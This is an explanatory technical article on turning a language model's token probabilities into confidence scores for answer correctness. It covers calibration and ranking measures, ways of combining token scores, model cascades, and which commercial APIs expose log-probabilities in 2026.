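# Token probabilities as a cheap test of whether a language model's answer is correct

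## What do token probabilities measure, and what makes a correctness signal good?

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Before writing each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. Whoever runs the model can record these probabilities with almost no extra computation and combine them into a confidence score, a single number for each answer that is higher when the answer is more likely to be correct. Engineers use such scores to decide whether to show an answer, withhold it, or pass the question to a more expensive model. The score requires no training, labelled examples or second model, but how far it can be trusted depends on what the token probabilities measure.

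### From tokens to the probability of an answer

Suppose a user asks a model who wrote *Middlemarch*. The model computes a raw score for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum, so the probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. Suppose "George" gets 0.90. The program running the model picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random in proportion to the probabilities (sampling). It picks "George", adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. "Eliot" then gets 0.98. On the third pass, the token that ends the answer gets 0.95, and the model stops.

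The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three: 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.95, or about 0.84. In general, for an answer of n tokens,

P(answer | question) = p(t₁ | question) × p(t₂ | question, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁).

This is the chain rule of probability, which is exact. However, a long answer can have a tiny probability even when every token is likely. For example, an answer of 200 tokens at 0.95 each has a probability of about 0.00004. People therefore work with the log-probability, the natural logarithm of a token's probability. It is 0 for a probability of 1, −0.69 for 0.5 and −4.6 for 0.01. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, here −0.105 − 0.020 − 0.051 = −0.18. The most common confidence score is that sum divided by the number of tokens.

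### The probability of the words is not the probability of the claim

The 0.84 is the probability that this model, given this question, writes exactly "George Eliot" and stops, not the probability that George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*.

The probability a model gives an answer can differ from the probability that the answer is correct, because the same claim can be worded in many ways. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of France, which might write "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If it writes these with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is always right, but no single answer has a probability above 0.5.

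Probability also splits when a question has several right answers. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested OpenAI's GPT-3 on arithmetic questions that included "Name any prime number below 208". There are 46 correct answers, so a model that spread its probability evenly over them would give each about 2%. They treated the normalised log-probability of GPT-3's answer as the chance that the answer was right, and compared it with a constant guess fixed using other questions. On questions with several right answers, the log-probability did worse than the constant, with a mean squared error of 37.4 against 34.1 (in percentage terms, lower is better). On multiplication and division, where only one answer is right, it did clearly better, with 10.4 against 15.3.

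A token probability can also overstate how likely an answer is to be correct. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) give the example of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. A model that aims to predict the toss correctly as often as possible should write "heads" every time, so the word has a probability of 1 even though the event has a probability of 0.6. If a model merely continues text, its probabilities instead reflect what people choose to write down. Wagner and Abend cite a finding that language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. They conclude that treating the probability of an answer's words as the model's confidence in it is a "category error".

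It seems right that nobody should read 0.84 as an 84% chance of being correct without checking. But answers with higher probability may still be right more often than answers with lower probability, and for many purposes that is all a system needs. The literal reading is also defensible for multiple-choice questions, where a single token, the letter, is the entire answer and no paraphrases compete with it. Language models first learn to predict ordinary text, a stage called pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues point to strong evidence that models with only this training give next-token probabilities that typically match how often each token actually comes next, though later stages of training can disturb this match.

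### Ranking the answers and getting the numbers right

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Discrimination is how well it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. Calibration is how closely it matches the fraction of answers that are correct, so that 70% of the answers scored 0.7 are correct. A score can do well on one and badly on the other, as an invented example with ten answers shows.

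| Answer | Correct? | Score | Squeezed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| B | yes | 0.90 | 0.990 |
| C | yes | 0.85 | 0.985 |
| D | no | 0.80 | 0.980 |
| E | yes | 0.70 | 0.970 |
| F | yes | 0.60 | 0.960 |
| G | no | 0.50 | 0.950 |
| H | yes | 0.40 | 0.940 |
| I | no | 0.30 | 0.930 |
| J | no | 0.20 | 0.920 |

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct answers that pass a threshold against the share of wrong answers that pass it, as the threshold moves. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so one can compute it by counting pairs. Six correct answers and four wrong ones (D, G, I and J) make 24 pairs. Three correct answers outscore D, five outscore G, and all six outscore I and J. The correct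 answer therefore scores higher in 3 + 5 + 6 + 6 = 20 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83.

Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value below 0.5 means the score tends to rank wrong answers above right ones. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) offer a rough scale, which they call debatable: above 0.9 is excellent, 0.8 to 0.9 is good, 0.7 to 0.8 is fair, 0.6 to 0.7 is poor, and anything lower is a failure.

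The last column shows the scores squeezed towards 1 by the formula 0.9 + 0.1 × score. This doesn't change the order of the answers, so the same 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is still 0.83. But the new scores are far too high as probabilities, because they average 0.96 and only six answers in ten are correct.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, puts a figure on this. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, made it their main measure, crediting it to earlier work from 2015. To compute it, sort the answers into bins by score. In each bin, take the difference between the average score and the share of correct answers, ignoring the sign. Then average these gaps, weighting each bin by how many answers it holds. With five equal bins, the original scores give:

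| Bin | Answers | Average score | Share correct | Gap | Gap × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.8 | A, B, C | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | D, E | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | F, G | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | H, I | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| up to 0.2 | J | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The ECE is the sum of the last column, 0.14. After the squeeze all ten answers fall into the top bin, where the average score is 0.962 and the share correct 0.60, and the ECE jumps to 0.36. (Ten answers are far too few for a serious estimate. With two bins instead of five, the original scores would have an ECE of 0.06.)

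Conversely, a score can be perfectly calibrated but useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. If all ten answers get a score of 0.6, the ECE is zero because 60% of them are correct. The AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie, and a tie counts as half.

Real classifiers behave much like the squeezed column. Their probabilities can be misleading taken alone but still rank right choices above wrong ones well. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained networks to recognise images and recorded the probability of the category each network chose. On handwritten digits, the network's wrong choices had an average probability of 86%, and a picture of random noise got 91%. Yet the AUROC for telling right choices from wrong ones was 0.97, and on a harder set with 100 categories it was 0.87.

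Bad calibration is also easier to fix than bad ranking. Chen, Sahiner and colleagues (2016) showed in *Calibration of medical diagnostic classifier scores to the probability of disease* that a diagnostic score on an arbitrary scale can be converted into a probability without losing discrimination, provided that higher scores always map to higher probabilities. The conversion requires cases with known outcomes, so turning a raw token-probability score into a trustworthy percentage takes labelled answers, even though computing the raw score does not. Because this kind of conversion preserves the order of the scores, it cannot fix a score that ranks the answers wrongly.

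Token probabilities can fail on either count, and they depend heavily on the text before the answer. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, giving 20 combinations with 734 to 1,155 questions each. They kept every answer fixed and changed only the text before it when they measured its token probabilities. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question, and 0.732 when it followed the prompt under which the model had originally written it, which also asked how likely the answer was to be correct. Average AUROC rose from 0.568 to 0.757, so the change of context altered how the answers ranked as well as raising their scores. Average ECE barely moved, from 0.309 to 0.308, because scores that had mostly been too low were now too high, so ECE alone would not have shown the improvement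 in ranking.

### What a system does with the score

The simplest use of a correctness signal is to abstain, which means the system withholds an answer or sends it to a person when its score is below a threshold. The second is escalation, where the system passes the question from a cheap model to a stronger one. The third is best-of-N, where the model writes several answers to one question and the system keeps the one with the highest score.

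For all three, ranking matters more than calibration. A company that can afford to escalate 30% of its questions can escalate the 30% with the lowest scores, even if the scores aren't accurate as probabilities. Calibration becomes important when someone wants to weigh the chance of an error against a price. For best-of-N, a good AUROC can be misleading because it is usually computed by comparing answers to *different* questions. A score that is high on easy questions and low on hard ones can have a respectable AUROC and still not help pick the right answer from ten attempts at the same hard question.

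A cascade runs a cheaper model first, checks its answer, and escalates to a stronger model only if the answer seems inadequate. Moslem and Kelleher (2026), in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, distinguish this from a router, which picks a model based on the question before any model has generated text. An answer's token probabilities exist only once a model has generated it, so they naturally suit cascades.

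A cascade runs the cheap model on every question, so it costs more than a router that sends the same share of questions to the strong model, leaving aside the cost of the router itself. Suppose the cheap model costs 1 unit per question, the strong one costs 10, and the strong one handles 30% of the questions. The router then spends 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 3.7 units per question on average, and the cascade spends 1 + 0.3 × 10 = 4. In return for the extra 0.3 units, the cascade can check the cheap model's answer before deciding whether to use the strong one. *RLCascadeRouter* (2026) describes another tradeoff between the two methods. A router that decides once cannot revise its choice after seeing the result, while a conventional cascade can reconsider but must move to the next model in a fixed order. Many working systems combine routing and cascading.

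A cascade can also get its score from a learned verifier, a model trained on labelled answers to predict whether an answer, or one step of its reasoning, is correct. A verifier can use the content of the answer, but someone has to collect the labels, train it and run it.

### Chow's rule

The idea of acting on a classifier's own probability is much older than language models. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), C. K. Chow asked when a pattern-recognition system should decline to classify its input. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a mistake and some smaller amount c for a refusal. If the most likely category has probability p, classifying the input carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so the system should refuse whenever p is below 1 − c. If c is 0.2, the threshold is 0.8. A p of 0.88 then leads to the same decision as a p of 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based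 on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) observes, so the probabilities only need to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

Chow's proof that this rule is the best possible assumes the system has the true probabilities. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) notes that these are usually unknown in real problems, and that the rule performs poorly when the estimates are far off. The squeezed scores above are an extreme case. All exceed 0.9, so with a refusal cost of 0.2 the rule accepts all ten answers, including the four wrong ones.

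Cascades use the same rule, but call the larger model instead of refusing to answer. In *Language Model Cascades*, Gupta, Narasimhan and colleagues (2024) applied the rule to models that write text. They replaced the probability of a category with the log-probability of the whole answer, which they named Chow-Sum, or with that figure divided by the number of tokens, which they named Chow-Average. The rule doesn't carry over exactly, because a classifier produces one probability distribution for each input, while a language model produces one for every token, and its answers vary in length. The cascade's designer therefore has to choose how to combine the token probabilities into a single number, and that choice affects which answers the cascade escalates.

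## How are many token probabilities reduced to one score?

Suppose a cheap model has answered three questions, and the budget lets a cascade escalate only one. Answer A has three tokens, each with a probability of 0.8. Answer B has 20 tokens, each at 0.95. Answer C has 20 tokens, 19 at 0.99 and one at 0.2. The formula used to combine the token probabilities into one score determines which question the cascade escalates.

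| Score | A | B | C | Order, most confident first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | −0.67 | −1.03 | −1.80 | A, B, C |
| Mean log-probability | −0.22 | −0.05 | −0.09 | B, C, A |
| Lowest token probability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.20 | B, A, C |
| Median token probability | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.99 | C, B, A |

The sum and the minimum send C to the stronger model, while the mean and the median send A. C might be a sentence of predictable words around a single date, and the date might be the token at 0.2. That token has a log-probability of −1.61, but averaged over 20 tokens it lowers the mean by only 0.08, so C still scores better than A. It has no effect on the median. But the 0.2 token might instead be a harmless choice between "began" and "started". The two cases can't be distinguished from the probabilities alone, and much of the work on confidence scores tries to distinguish them.

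### The sum, the mean and length bias

The sum is the total of the log-probabilities of an answer's n tokens, and the mean is that total divided by n. No log-probability is above zero, so an extra token can't raise the sum. B's tokens are all more likely than A's, but B has the lower sum because it has more tokens. Dividing by n removes this automatic penalty for length. Raising *e* to the power of the mean gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.80 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.91 for C. This isn't a true probability, since the geometric means of all possible answers don't add up to 1. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* to the power of minus the mean. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025) note in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* that picking the answer with the lowest perplexity is the same as picking the one with the highest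 mean log-probability.

Normalising for length makes little difference when answers are only a few words long. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compared raw and length-normalised probabilities as one component of a larger score, using short answers to questions about images. The choice changed AUROC by 0.01 or less, and neither version was consistently better.

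Whether a score sums or averages the token log-probabilities matters a good deal for longer answers. Gupta and colleagues carried out the first systematic study of these two scores, which they call Chow-Sum and Chow-Average, in cascades of text-writing models. They used FLAN-T5, an older family of models with 80 million to 11 billion parameters, mostly with Base as the smaller model and Large as the larger one. In French-to-English translation, the sum mostly sent long translations to the larger model, while the mean over-corrected for length and mostly sent short ones. This is likely because FLAN-T5's token probabilities tended to rise as a translation went on, so long translations had a larger share of high-probability tokens, which raised their average.

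Length did carry some useful information, however. The longest translations often got stuck repeating a phrase ("a little bit a little bit"), which is a good reason to call a better model. An ideal rule, which escalates where the larger model's translation is better by the widest margin, also tended to escalate long outputs, though less strongly than the sum did.

The same biases appear in newer models. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) fitted a straight line between each score and output length, using 2,000 examples from each of several translation, summarisation and maths datasets. With Llama 3.1 8B on four translation pairs, uncertainty measured by the sum rose with length, with slopes of 0.33 to 0.52 on normalised scales. Uncertainty measured by perplexity, which is based on the mean, fell with length, but much less steeply, with slopes of −0.07 to −0.08.

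They correct a score by subtracting the value the line predicts for an output of that length. For translation this needs no labels, because quality barely depends on length. In grade-school maths, longer solutions were more often wrong, presumably because harder problems take more steps, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. For maths they therefore fit a second line, of quality against length, and add that trend back, which requires labelled answers. They measured the benefit with the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 a perfect one. On the maths problems, the correction raised this ratio by 0.09 for perplexity but did not change it for the sum, which already ranks long solutions low.

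Length can also distort the experiments that compare scores. Researchers often mark answers automatically by their word overlap with a reference answer, and the common ROUGE-L (F1) measure gives long answers lower marks even when they are right. A confidence score that also falls with length will then seem to predict correctness better than it does. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight scores on four models and four datasets under seven ways of marking. Answer length alone was a competitive confidence score under word-overlap marking but came last when a language model did the marking. Human judgements of 450 answers agreed best with the language-model marking. Older results that favour the sum are therefore somewhat suspect if they rely on word overlap.

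### The lowest token and the quantiles

The minimum and the median are both quantiles, meaning values a given fraction of the way up the list of token probabilities when it is sorted from lowest to highest. The minimum is at 0, the median at 0.5 and the maximum at 1. Gupta and colleagues tested a range of quantiles as scores on 17 datasets. For each score, they varied the escalation threshold, plotted the quality of the cascade's answers against the share of questions escalated, and measured the area under the curve. The table shows the percentage change in that area compared with escalating at random, for four of the datasets.

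| Dataset | Sum | Mean | Lowest token | 0.4 quantile | 0.8 quantile | Learned combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (does one sentence follow from another?) | −2.6 | −0.3 | −2.0 | +5.1 | +7.3 | +10.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | −13.1 | +3.6 | −13.1 | +4.8 | +2.4 | +15.5 |
| TyDiQA (questions in Swahili) | +9.7 | −5.2 | +7.1 | −9.0 | −9.7 | +5.2 |
| WMT (French to English) | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.8 | −1.0 | +2.2 | +3.0 |

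No fixed formula does well in all four rows. The 0.8 quantile is the best untrained score on MNLI but the worst on the Swahili questions. The sum is the best on the Swahili questions but far worse than chance on TriviaQA. Different quantiles also detect different faults. In translation, the lowest token probability flagged repetitions and the "??" that FLAN-T5 produced for characters outside its vocabulary. The 0.8 quantile flagged short outputs, again because probabilities tend to rise as the text goes on.

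The last column shows results for a small neural network that takes the quantiles, the sum and the mean as inputs. For tasks with right and wrong answers, Gupta and colleagues trained it to predict whether the large model would be right where the small one was wrong. It was the best or joint best of these scores on 10 of the 17 datasets, and was close behind on most of the others. But training it requires labelled questions with answers from both models, which gives up the main attraction of a token-probability score. FLAN-T5 is also small and old by current standards, so the finding that the best formula depends on the task probably matters more than any particular figure in the table.

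The lowest token probability should be a good test for computer code, because a single wrong symbol can break a program. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Entropy*, tested this on 1,055 Python problems, counting a program as correct if it passed all its tests. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the geometric mean of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.580, little better than guessing, while the lowest token probability had an AUROC of 0.762. The minimum also had a higher AUROC than the geometric mean for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.773 against 0.691) and Flash-Lite (0.783 against 0.761). For OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, it was about 0.02 lower in both cases.

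The minimum has its own length bias because a longer answer has more chances to contain an unlikely token, and in the translation experiments it too escalated longer outputs. It also can't distinguish doubt about the content from doubt about the wording. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that the tokens that most often had low probabilities in written reasoning included expressions of doubt, such as "confuse" and "misunderstood", but also interchangeable words, such as "Okay", "Alright" and "Just". As a compromise, *Lowest Span Confidence* (2026) proposes scoring an answer by its least confident stretch of text instead of its least confident token. A similar method that scores windows of tokens has become popular for long reasoning.

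### Scores that use the tokens the model didn't write

The scores so far use only the probability of each token that the model wrote. Three others also use the alternatives at each position. If p₍₁₎ and p₍₂₎ are the two highest probabilities and the vocabulary has V tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_V,

margin = p₍₁₎ − p₍₂₎

entropy = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + p_V log p_V)

self-certainty = −(log(V × p₁) + log(V × p₂) + … + log(V × p_V)) / V

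The usual score for a whole answer is the average of a measure such as margin, entropy or self-certainty over all token positions. A high margin or self-certainty indicates confidence, and a high entropy indicates doubt. Kang and colleagues introduced self-certainty for choosing among several answers to the same question. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far the model's token distribution is from a uniform one, in which every token is equally likely.

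An invented vocabulary of four tokens shows how the scores differ. The top token has a probability of 0.7 in both columns. In the first column, the other three tokens have a probability of 0.1 each. In the second, one of them has nearly all of the remaining 0.3.

| Score | 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.298, 0.001, 0.001 | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of the top token | −0.36 | −0.36 | tie |
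| Margin | 0.60 | 0.40 | first |
| Entropy | 0.94 | 0.62 | second |
| Self-certainty | 0.43 | 2.46 | second |

The margin is lower in the second column because another token is also likely. Entropy is lower there too, which indicates less doubt, because only two tokens have much probability. Self-certainty is much higher because it weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so the two tokens at 0.001 contribute more than the two likely ones. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens or more, and nearly all of the score comes from tokens that the model would almost never write.

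The margin requires only the top two probabilities, but exact entropy and self-certainty require the full distribution, which many commercial services don't return. Bouchard and colleagues approximate entropy from the few most likely tokens, rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1. Self-certainty can't be approximated this way because it depends on the tokens that are left out.

In the Python experiment, averaging the margin or the approximate entropy over all tokens gave an AUROC within about 0.03 of the geometric mean's for every model. The method of combining positions could matter much more. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the approximate entropy (rescaled so that higher means more confident) had an AUROC of 0.582 when averaged and 0.770 when only the least confident position was used. Using only that position gave a higher AUROC than averaging for all five models, though the gain was under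 0.01 for the two GPT-4o models.

*REWIND* (2026) reports the reverse for written reasoning. It compared the average entropy across a response, the peak entropy, and the largest jump in entropy from one token to the next. The average separated right from wrong responses best, with an AUROC of 0.746. On 88% of the questions that had both right and wrong responses, the wrong ones had higher average entropy. A plausible explanation is that prose reasoning contains many choices between words that don't affect the answer, such as "Okay" or "Alright", and these produce high peaks, while programs contain fewer such choices.

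### The letter in multiple choice

In a multiple-choice question the model can answer with one letter, so there is nothing to add up or average. But one choice remains. The raw score is the probability of the chosen letter among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The renormalised score divides it by the total probability of the valid letters:

renormalised score = P(chosen letter) / (P(A) + P(B) + P(C) + P(D))

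Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.30 and the other three letters 0.10 between them, with the remaining 0.60 on words such as "The" that would open a sentence. The raw score is 0.30 and the renormalised score is 0.30/0.40, or 0.75. On another question, the chosen letter might have 0.50 and the four letters together 0.98, for scores of 0.50 and 0.51. The two scores therefore rank these answers in opposite orders. The raw score mixes doubt about the answer with doubt about the format. Renormalising removes the doubt about the format, but it also hides any sign that the model was about to write something other than a letter.

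Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, measured how much the choice between raw and renormalised probabilities affects calibration. They tested five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on five datasets with five versions of the prompt, using 500 questions for each of the 125 combinations. Switching between the two definitions changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average. Part of this effect arose because they used one rule to read the model's letter and another to mark it. With a single rule for both, the average change was 0.114. In the most extreme case, Mistral 7B judging the sentiment of film reviews, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with renormalised ones. Papers often use the same name for both versions, so two calibration figures for the same model may not be comparable.

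Even a single token takes some care to score, because the program must first find it. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) reads the probabilities of the ratings 1 to 5 from models that grade other models' output. It notes that the reasoning before the rating may contain other digits, as in "Step 2", and that some tokenisers attach a space to the digit. A rating may also be missing from the list of alternatives that the service returns. The paper assigns missing ratings a probability of 0.00001, which affected under 0.5% of the Gemini outputs.

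*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) handles the same problem more carefully. It measures the margin between the log-probability of the chosen letter and that of the best other letter, using a service that returned only the top five tokens. When no other letter is among the five, the true margin is at least the gap between the chosen letter's log-probability and the lowest one returned, so the paper records that gap as a lower bound. Treating the bound as the true value would understate the margin where the model is most certain. No other letter was returned for 261 of 12,672 answers, so the problem was rare with that model and those questions.

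### Giving more weight to the words that matter

The trouble with answer C was that the mean gives the date and the filler around it equal weight. An obvious remedy is a weighted average:

weighted score = w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + … + wₙ log pₙ

where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the answer's tokens and the weights add up to 1. If every weight is 1/n, this is the mean log-probability. If the doubtful token in C had half the weight and the other 19 tokens shared the rest, the score would be about −0.81, and C would fall from second place to last.

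In *Shifting Attention to Relevance*, Duan, Cheng and colleagues (2023) weight each token by how much the answer's meaning changes when that token is removed, as measured by a separate language model. In "density of an object", given as the answer to a question about mass and volume, removing "density" changes the meaning far more than removing "of" does. In answers from OPT, an older 13-billion-parameter model, tokens whose removal barely changed the meaning accounted for most of the total uncertainty. This is partly because there are so many of them and the total adds up their contributions instead of averaging them.

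The gain from the weights was modest. Across four chat models and two question sets, with five sampled answers per question, the weighted score (TokenSAR) averaged an AUROC of 0.678, against 0.644 for the length-normalised score and 0.675 for the plain sum. The evaluation used ROUGE-L to mark answers, a kind of marking that Santilli and colleagues found to favour the sum, so the comparison with the sum may be unfair to the weighted score, though it's hard to say by how much.

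*MARS* (Bakman, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents a second method, which has somewhat better evidence. Each token's weight is the average of the usual 1/n and the token's importance to answering the question. The method works with phrases instead of single tokens, because a name such as "Shakespeare" may be split into "Shake" and "speare", and the second part is almost certain after the first. Giving a phrase's whole weight to its least certain token worked about as well as sharing it equally among the tokens, but giving it to the most certain token cut the AUROC for Llama 2 7B on trivia questions from about 0.75 to 0.70.

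Across three question sets and five models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, MARS raised the AUROC of the mean log-probability by 0.028 on average and by 0.058 at most. A language model graded the answers, so length bias is less of a concern here. On 415 medical questions, where answers run to several sentences, the gain was only 0.005. MARS needs a second model to compute the weights, but that model has 110 million parameters and adds only about 1.5% to the computation of a 7-billion-parameter model.

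Weighting may also make a threshold easier to reuse on a different dataset. In *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used 500 questions from one dataset to choose thresholds meant to catch a given share of wrong answers, then measured the share they caught among 1,000 trivia questions. With Llama 3 8B and thresholds chosen on a different set of factual questions, the plain mean missed its target by 0.093 on average and MARS by 0.025. With GPT-4o-mini the two were about equal. LARS, a small model trained on labelled answers to combine the token probabilities, did worse than either. It missed by 0.289 for GPT-4o-mini when its threshold was chosen on maths problems.

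*Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain* (2025) uses the model's attention weights to select the important tokens to score. These weights determine how much each earlier token contributes to the prediction of the next one. The method requires no training or second model, but it requires access to the model's internals, which commercial services don't provide.

### Which tokens to score

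If a program can locate the answer in the output, it can score only those tokens and skip the weights. This may matter as much as the choice of formula. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) had Google's Gemma 2 2B write its output in a fixed structure, with one field for a short answer and another for a detailed one. The mean log-probability had an AUROC of 0.80 over the short answer field and only 0.64 over the whole output. The result comes from one small model and 10,705 answers, about 98% of them to a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a given passage. It probably holds more widely, because brackets and field names are nearly certain whether the answer is right or wrong, and a detailed explanation adds many choices of wording.

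Even when only the right tokens are scored, the score works better for some kinds of field than for others. In *Improving Cascade Routing for Structured Attribute Generation with Heterogeneous Confidence*, Mansoori, Scarinci and colleagues (2026) used a version of Qwen3-4B trained to fill in product details for Amazon's catalogue, and removed the formatting tokens before taking the mean. On a test set of about 408,000 examples, the AUROC for values the model supplied was 0.86 for numbers, 0.78 for yes-or-no fields, 0.74 for choices from a fixed list and 0.72 for free text. Free text can be worded in many ways, which splits the probability as in the "Paris" example, but that can't explain the gap between numbers and yes-or-no fields. They recommend a cascade with a separate threshold for each kind of field.

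Structured output can also distort the probabilities themselves. To guarantee a valid format, many programs block every token that would break it and rescale the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a field must contain a digit, and the model gives "7" a probability of 0.02 and all the other digits together 0.002, because it was about to write that the number is unreadable. After rescaling, "7" has a probability of 0.91. *Native Association* (2026), a system that reads the numbers on players' shirts, avoids this by running the finished output through the model again without the block and taking the geometric mean of the original probabilities in each field. The extra pass adds about 10% to the generation time.

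A document may also contain no value for a field that the model is told to fill in. *Beyond Logprobs* (2026), which extracts data from documents, points out that the model will tend to produce something plausible anyway. Its system therefore makes a second call, in which the model lists whatever values it finds in the document without being asked about each field. If a value appears only in the first call, the system lowers its confidence in that value, however high its token probabilities are.

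## Which models let users read token probabilities?

Every score described so far requires the model's token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are free to download, can read them. Commercial models run on their providers' servers, and customers use them through an API (application programming interface), which returns only what the provider chooses to send. By late 2026, several of the strongest commercial models returned text without probabilities, while some cheaper ones still returned both under certain settings.

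| Model | Does it return token log-probabilities? |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning switched off |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | With reasoning switched off, but with faults |
| GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| Gemini 3, 3.1 and 3.6 | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, though one user reported losing them on Gemini 2.5 |
| Claude | Apparently not |
| Open-weight models run locally | Yes, for every token in the vocabulary |

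### OpenAI

Most of OpenAI's current models are reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. A setting called reasoning effort controls how much they write, and some models let the customer set it to "none". OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove log-probabilities from requests with any other setting. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer "none", so they can presumably return log-probabilities. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol always reason, so they can't return them. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also says that GPT-6 Astra doesn't support log-probabilities.

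Price alone doesn't determine whether a model lets users read token probabilities. GPT-6 Sol does, but GPT-6.1 Sol, which OpenAI released one week later at the same input and output prices, does not.

It is less clear whether GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, released on 17 November 2026, return log-probabilities. Their changelog entry doesn't mention them. OpenAI's API reference page, *Create a model response*, doesn't resolve the question either. Its example uses GPT-6.2 Astra and the sample reply has a field for log-probabilities, but the sample is a template showing the fields a reply can contain, not necessarily those this model returns. A test request would show whether a model returns log-probabilities.

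Older models are a fallback. OpenAI still listed GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o in autumn 2026, and neither reasons before answering.

### Google and Anthropic

Google's Gemini 3 models returned log-probabilities at first. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one user reported that requests to the preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day, then failed with the message "Logprobs is not supported for this model". A second user lost access to log-probabilities on the same day and added that Gemini 2.5 had stopped returning them too.

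Later, J_Kvt found that neither Gemini 3.1 Pro nor Gemini 3.6 Flash returned log-probabilities through either of Google's APIs, while Gemini 2.5 Flash did (*Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*). Either Google restored them for 2.5 or the earlier failure was temporary. When J_Kvt asked whether the missing log-probabilities were a bug or a decision, someone replied that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that the 3.X models no longer return them. A forum reply is weaker evidence than official documentation, and this one doesn't cover Gemini 4.

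Anthropic's API for its Claude models appears not to offer log-probabilities at all.

### Why providers might withhold them

Neither the reply to J_Kvt nor OpenAI's changelog entry for GPT-6 Astra gave a reason for the restriction. In the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a developer had used log-probabilities to judge answers drawn from retrieved documents, and had to give them up on moving from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5 mini. Another user guessed that OpenAI had dropped the feature because it already ran a separate calculation to hide information about special tokens, the markers that structure a conversation. OpenAI may also have wanted to make its models harder to copy, since probabilities carry more information than text alone and make it easier to train a copy from a model's outputs, but this is also a guess.

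### A probability for a yes-or-no question

OpenAI sells a partial substitute, the Decisions API. *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a service built on GPT-6 Luna for questions with a limited set of answers. The developer supplies a question and some context. The service then estimates the probability that a condition is true, picks one of several options, or rates the input against a rubric, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026).

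Willison (2026) reports in *Release* that the service returned a probability of 0.0 when asked whether a photo of two pelicans contained any mammals. The figure is presumably rounded, which could matter for ranking because no threshold can separate answers that share a score of 0.0 or 1.0.

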